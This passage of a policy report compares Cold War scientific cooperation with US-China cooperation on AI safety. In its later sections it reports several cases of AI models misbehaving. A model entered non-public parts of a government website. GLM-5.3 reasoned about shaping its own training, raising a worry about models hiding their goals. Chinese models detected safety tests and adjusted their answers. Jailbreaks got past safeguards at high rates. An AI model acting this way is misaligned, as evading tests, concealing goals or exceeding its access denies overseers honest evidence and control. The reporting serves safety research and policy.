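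The council's project may have mattered as much as the official experiment. In 1986 the council agreed with the Soviet Academy to put three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. By allowing them, Moscow showed that it would now accept monitoring on its territory, which had been one of the hardest issues in the earlier talks. The White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress to expand the work with twelve government stations. American universities then negotiated their own agreement with the Academy, and by the early 1990s a joint network was operating across the former Soviet Union.

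### Why the results differed

| Case | What the rivals shared | Agreement | Time taken | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Observations, plans and some scientists | Antarctic Treaty | Signed 11 months after the IGY ended | New claims, and the option of basing combat forces there |
| Satellites | Orbits and some results | Outer Space Treaty | Over nine years after Sputnik | Territory and nuclear weapons in space, but not missiles |
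| Conference of Experts | Test data and detection methods | Partial test ban | Nearly five years | Tests above ground and under water, but not below ground |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Measurements at each other's sites and past yields | Threshold treaty in force | 28 months after the experiment, 16 years after signing | Tests above 150 kilotons, which both had said they would not conduct |

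In every case, the governments kept what they valued most. The threshold treaty is the clearest example. In 1974 the head of the American arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the defense secretary insisted on 150. Both countries then had almost two years to test larger warheads before the limit applied. By 1988, more accurate missiles had made very powerful warheads less important. The experiment removed an objection to a limit that would restrict either side only a little. A complete ban would have restricted them much more, because both countries were still designing weapons they wanted to test.

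Science was most useful when negotiators had a narrow question that an experiment could answer. The teams in 1988 had to find out how accurately they could measure an explosion of about 150 kilotons. Of the four ways shared science might help (trust, information, a forum and a legal model), their work relied mainly on information. It is the closest precedent here for joint research on how to verify limits on AI. The experts of 1958 had a broader question and too little data, so the first new tests overturned their answer. When the Americans revised their estimates, the Soviets suspected a political motive. Sputnik's scientists had no treaty talks to inform, and neither did the scientists in Antarctica for most of the IGY, but governments in Antarctica needed a way to set aside their territorial claims more than they needed a measurement.

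Support from leaders also mattered, but it did not guarantee a treaty. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan all seem to have favoured a complete test ban but did not get one. Reagan opposed further limits on testing, yet his administration started the experiment that brought the threshold treaty into force. A leader had to want the particular limit on offer, accept some risk of undetected cheating, and persuade officials at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate also had to agree, so just over a third of senators could block a treaty the president wanted.

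The two nuclear cases were also connected. The seismologists who could measure Soviet tests in the 1980s used methods and instruments that governments had begun to fund because the talks of 1958 to 1963 had gone badly.

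## What AI safety work do rival countries share today?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, and some of their scientists were writing papers and public statements together. The most organised joint testing of AI models took place between the United States and friendly countries, without China. The United States and China have announced nothing comparable to the work of American and Soviet teams in 1988, who measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites.

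### Did the November talks happen?

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year. A month earlier, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). According to the Chinese state news agency's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

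The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account does not mention military decisions, so it is unclear whether the Chinese government thinks it has promised anything. The promise would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider can seldom tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

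The two governments had also promised a round of AI talks for November, but by early December there was no public sign that it had happened. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). A week later they still had not announced a date. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention AI talks. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the next round as set for that month. Officials may have met privately or postponed the talks until after Trump and Xi's next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

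In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent had given the fullest account of what the talks should cover. He said they should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange is the part of the plan closest to science. It would let each side learn how the other tests its models, without requiring either to test a model in front of the other or hand over its results. China's public summary of the plan does not list testing.

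### What the two governments agreed in September

The plan for these talks came out of Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Each government published its own text. The American wording appears in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), and the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

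| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence." The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government used "AI" in its own text. The two texts also differ slightly on dates. This could matter because, under the American wording, the technical conversations Rubio mentioned might already count as the promised exchange.

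Bessent had proposed the incident channel on 20 September, when he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. He wanted each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China first publicly accepted the idea at the summit a few days later.

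China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry's spokesperson said He and Bessent led the two sides, according to the state broadcaster's report (央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The officials who manage tariffs therefore also manage the talks on AI safety. They have the authority to make deals, which scientists lack, but a trade dispute could easily interrupt their work on AI. The IGY had some protection from such interruptions because CSAGI, its organising committee, was independent of governments.

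In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi had first agreed to hold such talks. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced the agreement on 19 May and said the two countries needed to work together on developing and governing AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Biden's officials had held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. The September meeting was the first under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted in advance.

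The two governments also disagree about where such talks should lead. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry replied that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The United States can accept a warning system between the two countries partly because it commits neither to anything further.

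### The incident channel

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. Nearly two months later, these questions were still open, and the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

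The threshold is difficult to set because AI companies have already had incidents that might or might not qualify. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. If the website had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American cyberattack, and a quick warning could have been very useful. But the US government would first have had to learn of the incident from the company, decide it was serious enough, and admit that an American model had broken into a Chinese system.

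In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before they face a crisis. Officials would find it easier to trust a channel in an emergency if they already used it for small matters.

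The channel is a confidence-building measure, like the statements on warships in Antarctic waters, but those statements were easier to check. If China did not report an incident inside a Chinese laboratory, the United States would have trouble finding out, and China would have the same problem with American companies. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding when both governments want to avoid one, but a lack of reports would be poor evidence that nothing had happened.

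### What the scientists share

Scientists have produced more, although most of it reviews existing research. The largest effort is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than a hundred experts, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second full edition, published in February 2026. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how well the known safeguards work, and leaves policy recommendations to governments. The experts noted, for example, that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested, which makes it harder to infer from a test how a model will behave in use.

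China was among about thirty countries and international organisations that backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States had backed the first edition, in January 2025, but not the second. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, told Time that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to sign. The report's value for diplomacy depends on rival governments accepting the same account of the facts, so the 2026 edition was less useful for that purpose than the first, even though scientists had more evidence to include.

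The United States has also resisted the United Nations panel. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members write an annual summary of the evidence. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Two Americans and two Chinese still sit on the panel, because members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. CSAGI similarly chose its members by discipline so that they would not represent governments.

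Smaller meetings have gone further on policy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in 2023 and bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, and called for red lines that countries could verify.

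These statements show that leading scientists in both countries can agree on what to worry about. They do not bind any company or government, and the scientists who attend are probably more worried than most of their colleagues. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 had a more practical purpose. In it, more than a hundred researchers and officials from eleven countries, including the United States and China, listed the safety problems they thought most needed research. The list gave them a common agenda, but each country's researchers still had to find their own money and do their own work.

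### How many papers do Americans and Chinese write together?

American and Chinese researchers also write AI papers together without needing a committee's approval. For many years they did so more often than researchers in any other pair of countries. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of these joint papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and was about 2.5 times the number for the next pair, Britain and China. But growth had slowed to 2.1 per cent between 2020 and 2021.

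The magazine Wired later counted papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

| NeurIPS | Papers | With authors at both American and Chinese institutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,497 | 134 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | 141 | 2.7% |

The number of joint papers rose slightly, but the conference grew faster. Wired took the figures as a sign that cooperation had survived the political tension, which is fair, since the two governments had done little to encourage it. But these papers cover machine learning in general, and safety is a small part of the field, so either conference presumably had far fewer joint safety papers.

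Counting co-authors also misses an important kind of sharing, the publication of model weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run those models. American researchers can then study a Chinese model without knowing anyone in China. Unlike many Soviet readings during the IGY, the weights arrive immediately and in full, but they come without the training data or the tests the developers ran.

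### The safety institutes and their joint tests

Several governments have set up public institutes to test advanced AI. In San Francisco in November 2024, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", which the American administration dislikes, and fits the members' joint work, which had mostly been learning how to measure AI systems.

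They carried out their first three joint tests between late 2024 and mid-2025.

| Test | Design | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | Members tested one American open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, several languages, and whether it stuck to the facts in a given text | Small differences in method changed the scores |
| Second, early 2025 | Members put more than 6,000 translated prompts, in ten languages and five categories of harm, to two models | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check automated grading |
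| Third, mid-2025 | Members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Settings such as how long an agent may work can affect the result |

The first lesson matters because if two institutes run what they believe is the same test on the same model and get different scores, neither can safely use its score to accuse a rival of releasing a dangerous model. American and Soviet seismologists had a similar problem, because explosions of the same size produced different seismic readings in the rock of Nevada and Kazakhstan. In the third test, the institutes said they cared more about how to test agents than about how well the agents performed.

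China had no single national institute when the network began. It was not a founding member and had not joined by the time the network changed its name. In February 2025 several Chinese universities and research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the counterpart of the Western institutes. The network could now invite this association, but the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls on chip exports to China. An invitation would therefore need support from officials who treat Chinese AI companies as rivals.

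The two countries instead test each other's models separately. In September 2025 the American center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When its testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models they chose. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominated. His reaction recalls the rival surveyors on the Antarctic Peninsula who used their maps to gain an advantage over each other. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had published its own risk tests of American and Chinese models two months before the American evaluation. Both studies contain useful measurements, but the testers had not agreed on a common method.

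### Which of these resembles the IGY?

| Activity | Kind of cooperation | American and Chinese part |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue and incident channel | Talk | Both governments |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Talk | Scientists from both countries |
| International AI Safety Report | Shared assessment | China backed the 2026 edition and the United States did not |
| UN scientific panel | Shared assessment | Scientists from both, over American objections |
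| Tests of each other's models | Parallel work | Each country on its own |
| Co-authored papers | Joint research, including some experiments | Individual researchers in both |
| The institutes' joint tests | Joint experiment | The United States is in the network and China is not |

The institutes' joint tests resemble the IGY most. Members agree on a method, run the tests at their own institutes with their own staff, and compare results, much as IGY stations did with CSAGI's manuals. But no rival country takes part, and in that respect the tests are closer to Hallett Station, which two allies shared.

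Of the activities that include both Americans and Chinese, only co-authored papers regularly involve joint research. These papers have no common programme, agreed calendar or archive, and a government could discourage them by refusing visas. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests the two governments could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Chan also warns that distrust could get in the way.

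### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, because whoever has more of them can train and run more powerful models. US officials still regard this lead as vital. Two weeks before the September talks, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

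Under the controls, a Chinese company could still use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time on them in a data centre abroad. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department moved to end this as part of further limits on China's access to advanced chips, AsiaOne reports.

Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best American chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence. He said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

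Negotiators have kept this dispute out of the AI talks. Greer said in September that export controls on chips and chipmaking machines were excluded, although Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, calls them the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The scientists in Paris in 1955 also left out the hardest question, but their gentlemen's agreement protected every country's position on it in the meantime. The United States has given China no such assurance about chips. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new restrictions would test how long the improvement in relations between the two countries could last.

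Bessent sees no contradiction between the agreement on military decisions and competition in AI. In the interview where he described the agreement, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

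## Which AI safety research could rivals share without arming each other?

AI safety results often describe how to measure or change the kind of system a rival is also building, so an American official who wants to keep the country's lead in AI has to ask what a Chinese laboratory could do with a shared result. IGY scientists seldom had this problem with magnetism. A magnetic reading from Mirny described the earth, and although a navy might find it useful, nobody could use it to build a better ship.

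Safety research can also make AI systems more powerful or more useful to a rival, an effect called capability spillover. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. This makes harmful answers less common, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, so a developer who adopts the method for safety also gets a better product.

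Tests can have the same effect. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. This helped testers, and developers later built the instruction into some of their models. Both examples appear in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 22 researchers.

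### Four risks

Universities and companies already screen their foreign partners. A university may check a co-author's name against sanctions lists and ask whether the co-author's institution has military links. These checks mainly cover the partner and the general subject. Bucknall and colleagues wanted to add questions about what a particular piece of AI safety research could do, and identified four risks.

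Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities in AI systems everywhere. A country that would rather keep such an advance to itself would lose by sharing it, and some research may be too dangerous to do even alone. Joint work could also help the rival in particular. If the leading country explains a technique it already uses, only the rival's models improve.

Partners might also have to reveal secrets that aren't about AI. For example, researchers need to know how a country's networks are protected to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to them. Finally, a partner could use the cooperation to do harm, either by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use or by misusing computers lent for the project.

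### Why protocols and verification come out best

The paper compares four areas in which people had already proposed or begun international cooperation. The ratings are as follows.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
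| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as a standard for how companies should assess a model's dangers before releasing it. They are the least risky of the four areas because their drafters mostly write down what all the parties already know. The main danger is that governments and companies could use standards bodies to favour their own industries, as they have sometimes done before. But a document that contains little new knowledge may also do little to make AI safer. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so protocols may not be the most useful.

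Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. For example, a developer names a dataset, and the other side checks only whether the model was trained on it, without having to discover what other data was used. The partners can therefore agree beforehand on what they will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over one another's territory but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Some checks, such as confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model, also reveal nothing about how to build a better one.

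Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its chips and its security. A partner that helped write the checking software might hide a flaw in it to fake compliance later. The paper suggests developing such software in public and paying outsiders to find its flaws. Developing methods jointly rather than in secret also makes each side more likely to trust them, as with the measurements that American and Soviet teams made together in 1988.

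These methods were still immature in 2025. Engineers can prove mathematically that some software meets its specification, but they could not do this for large language models. Ways of checking how a country uses its chips were at an early stage and would have to resist physical tampering. The low ratings therefore apply to research on verification, which is still far from producing a working inspection system.

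Infrastructure means the shared tools of research. A jointly owned computing centre would let scientists study very large models, but a partner could also use it to train a dangerous one. Joint ownership reduces that risk a little, because each partner might notice what the other is running. Software for organising tests is much safer to share, and the British safety institute already publishes its own.

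The risk of sharing evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, depends on what is being tested. Partners give away very little by testing whether a model produces false or biased statements. Testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge that governments guard, and a developer who wanted such a model could use the score to measure progress. The risk can easily vary more from one evaluation to another than between evaluations and verification.

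The ratings are reasoned judgements. The paper does not measure how much any shared test has helped a rival, or count the cases in which a partner has planted a backdoor. Several ratings are low because the partners could avoid sensitive topics, which assumes they can agree on what is sensitive. All 22 authors listed institutions in Europe or North America, so a Chinese official might rate the same research differently and worry more, for instance, about foreign inspectors in data centres. The comparison also leaves out research on training models to behave safely, which includes human feedback and probably has the greatest spillover.

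### An incident standard and a cyberattack test

A common standard for reporting AI incidents would be easy to share, and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 needs one. The two governments could write a form to record what kind of system was involved, what it did, whom it affected and whether anyone had stopped it.

Such a form would not help anyone train a more powerful model, so it would not advance AI generally. It would not give the rival an advantage either, because both sides would have the same blank form. Writing the form would not expose any secrets, but a completed report might. If an American company reported that its model had escaped from a test through a flaw in the company's software, Chinese officials would learn about the flaw, so the form should leave out technical details that the other side does not need. A government could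 also do harm during the drafting by pressing for a definition that covered its rival's likely incidents but not its own.

A joint test of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks would be much harder to share. Developers could train their models to score well on a good test, which could advance dangerous capabilities generally. The test could also help the rival in particular if the more skilled testers explained how they got the best performance out of a model, because the same instructions and software tools would make the rival's model a better attacker.

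Secrets would be hard to protect because a realistic test needs realistic targets. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. They used its models to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. A list of the vulnerabilities that nobody had yet fixed would be very valuable to an attacker. If each country let the other test its unreleased models, a tester might also copy a model or tamper with the equipment. Bucknall and colleagues think it unlikely that this would go completely unnoticed, but a government that noticed the theft could not get the copy back.

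The two governments could lower these risks by sharing less. Each could test its own models in private and tell the other only whether they exceeded an agreed limit. But each would have to trust the other's result unless scientists had already worked out how to verify it. Verification research might therefore have to come before most joint work on dangerous capabilities.

### Topics that interest both countries

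Even when research is low-risk, rivals can cooperate on it only if both governments want to discuss the subject. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such subjects in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own public.

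The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and read them line by line in the original languages. They labeled 430 passages by the AI risk or governance method each one discussed. Two of them then separately judged how much the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
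| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Rivals can study the same safety topic and still disagree about what to measure. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The test in American documents was whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon than the internet already did. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to name a poison and still fail the American one by helping a skilled chemist with a harmless-looking step.

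Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, while standards bodies deal with reliability and other questions of ordinary product safety. This division fits the Bucknall ratings well, since a standard for reliability is a protocol and both countries say they want reliable systems. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent papers would be.

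The American half of the comparison is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The researchers expected some American interests to outlast the change, including setting technical standards and limiting China's access to chips. The topics with strong overlap are a reasonable place to begin talks, but the study cannot show that either government would now share research on them.

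### The evidence Anthropic held back

Companies can be reluctant to share even a measurement, with no foreign government involved. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

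Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

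Anthropic's reason is plausible, given what METR saw. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the material, which included data on how Anthropic trained its models, how much computing power it used at each stage and how its unreleased models scored. A competitor could learn from this data which methods were worth copying. METR needed the same data to judge a danger, so the best evidence about safety was also commercially valuable. A government deciding what to tell Beijing would presumably withhold at least as much.

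The arrangement suggests one way for rivals to share conclusions without sharing all the evidence behind them. An outside reviewer sees the private evidence, reports what it means and says how much is missing. The reviewer can also disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

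This would be harder between the United States and China. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American reviewer that far, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to show the same data to a Chinese reviewer. The two governments would need a reviewer they both accepted, or a method of verification that didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

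### Testing GLM-5.3 without an agreement

Scientists can avoid much of this difficulty when a developer publishes its model's weights, as the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, did with GLM-5.3 in 2026.

While reading records of routine tests, Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, noticed that the AI model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models through training. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the tests did not mention training. For example, the model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman (2026) call this "update-aware reasoning" in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*.

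This reasoning matters because a model with bad goals could use it to hide them. The model might behave well during training so that its developers had nothing to correct, then pursue its own goals once people were using it. In the cases that Højmark and Newman saw, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit came from training that rewarded success, which led the model to reason about how to earn the reward.

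The finding would be fairly safe to share under all four headings. It describes a behaviour to look for, and it doesn't explain how to build a stronger model, reveal government secrets or give access to anyone's computers. Zhipu's engineers can use it as easily as American ones can, and people outside China benefit if they do.

Researchers can share tests across borders in the same way. Neo Research adapted Anthropic's test of whether models misbehave when something threatens their goals. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recognised the test and adjusted its answers in 60 per cent of cases. GLM 5.1, an earlier Zhipu model, did so in 39 per cent. These results point to a drawback of publishing tests. A developer can train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and later scores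 will then mean less.

Publishing a model also arms people whom neither government wants to help. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company then released them anyway, making the model available to defenders as well as attackers. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had an interest in that comparison, but the US government's testing centre had also assessed the model that month and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

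Open weights also don't let researchers look for this kind of reasoning during training, when Højmark and Newman argue it is most worrying. They say someone should look for it throughout training and not only in the finished model, but only the developer can do that or let others do it. Højmark and Newman urged companies that find such reasoning during training to disclose it publicly. The two governments could ask their companies to do the same, and a company could report the behaviour without explaining how it had trained the model.

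### The national-security objection

People can oppose sharing even if they accept everything scientists say about common dangers. They argue that the United States is ahead, so an equal exchange of techniques would help China more. China might also keep what it learned and give little back. A 2023 US executive order restricting investment abroad reflected this concern, warning against helping "countries of concern" improve their cyber capabilities, including through AI products. A safety project could provide such help by accident, and nobody can take back a technique once the other side understands it.

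This is a strong argument against a joint cyberattack test but a weak one against an incident form. It also has to account for existing collaboration. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Refusing all official cooperation would not stop this exchange, and would give governments less influence over its subjects.

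The leading country can also gain from helping its rival to be safe. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Few AI safety methods can be explained without revealing how the system they protect works, but those that can are good candidates for sharing, even if China offers nothing in return.

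Former American officials have also replied that talks are themselves a source of information. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco in July 2026 that dialogue was a form of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her saying that it let Americans see where China was going with AI, how it was getting there, and what had succeeded or failed. She added that a country that shut itself out would find it harder to understand the other side's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

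Berkner had put a similar argument in a secret annex, but Chu made hers in public, where Chinese officials could read it and tell their scientists to say less. Her argument applies equally to China, which would learn about American work from the same meetings. Whether the United States would gain on balance depends on what each side can already find out. The leading American companies, unlike many Chinese ones, keep their models closed, so China may have more to learn about the models themselves. American officials would gain most by asking about what published weights do not reveal, such as what Chinese developers saw during training and which incidents they had not disclosed.

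## Could AI safety science play the part the IGY played?

Rivals could share some AI safety research at little risk, but the IGY mattered to diplomats because of what they could agree on afterwards. Few writers, if any, seem to have used the IGY or Antarctica as a model for AI, and most compare AI with nuclear weapons. The closest comparison, reported by Quartz, comes from Verity Harding, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who argued that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 offers a roadmap for governing AI. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the International Dialogues on AI Safety to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* points to a research institute near Vienna that the United States and the Soviet Union helped found in 1972.

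Diplomats have found the Antarctic Treaty hard to copy even for other regions. In *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, the historian Ryan Musto finds that American officials first justified the treaty's arms control as an isolated case. Some negotiators soon wanted to try it elsewhere, but regional differences limited how much later plans could borrow from it. AI differs from Antarctica more than any other region does, so it helps to compare the two one condition at a time.

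### How the two cases compare

| Condition | Antarctica, 1957–59 | AI, 2026 | AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what the rivals contested | Low: no known minerals worth mining and no combat forces | Very high: a possible source of wealth and military power | Much less favourable |
| Presence of both rivals | Both ran stations | Both have leading AI companies | Similar |
| Deadline | The gentlemen's agreement ended with the IGY | None | Less favourable |
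| Legal formula | The Chilean plan of 1948 and eighteen months of practice | None that both have tried | Less favourable |
| Visibility | Inspectors could see most of what a station did | Outsiders can find a large data centre but cannot see what it computes | Less favourable |
| Control of the work | Governments | Mostly private companies | Less favourable |
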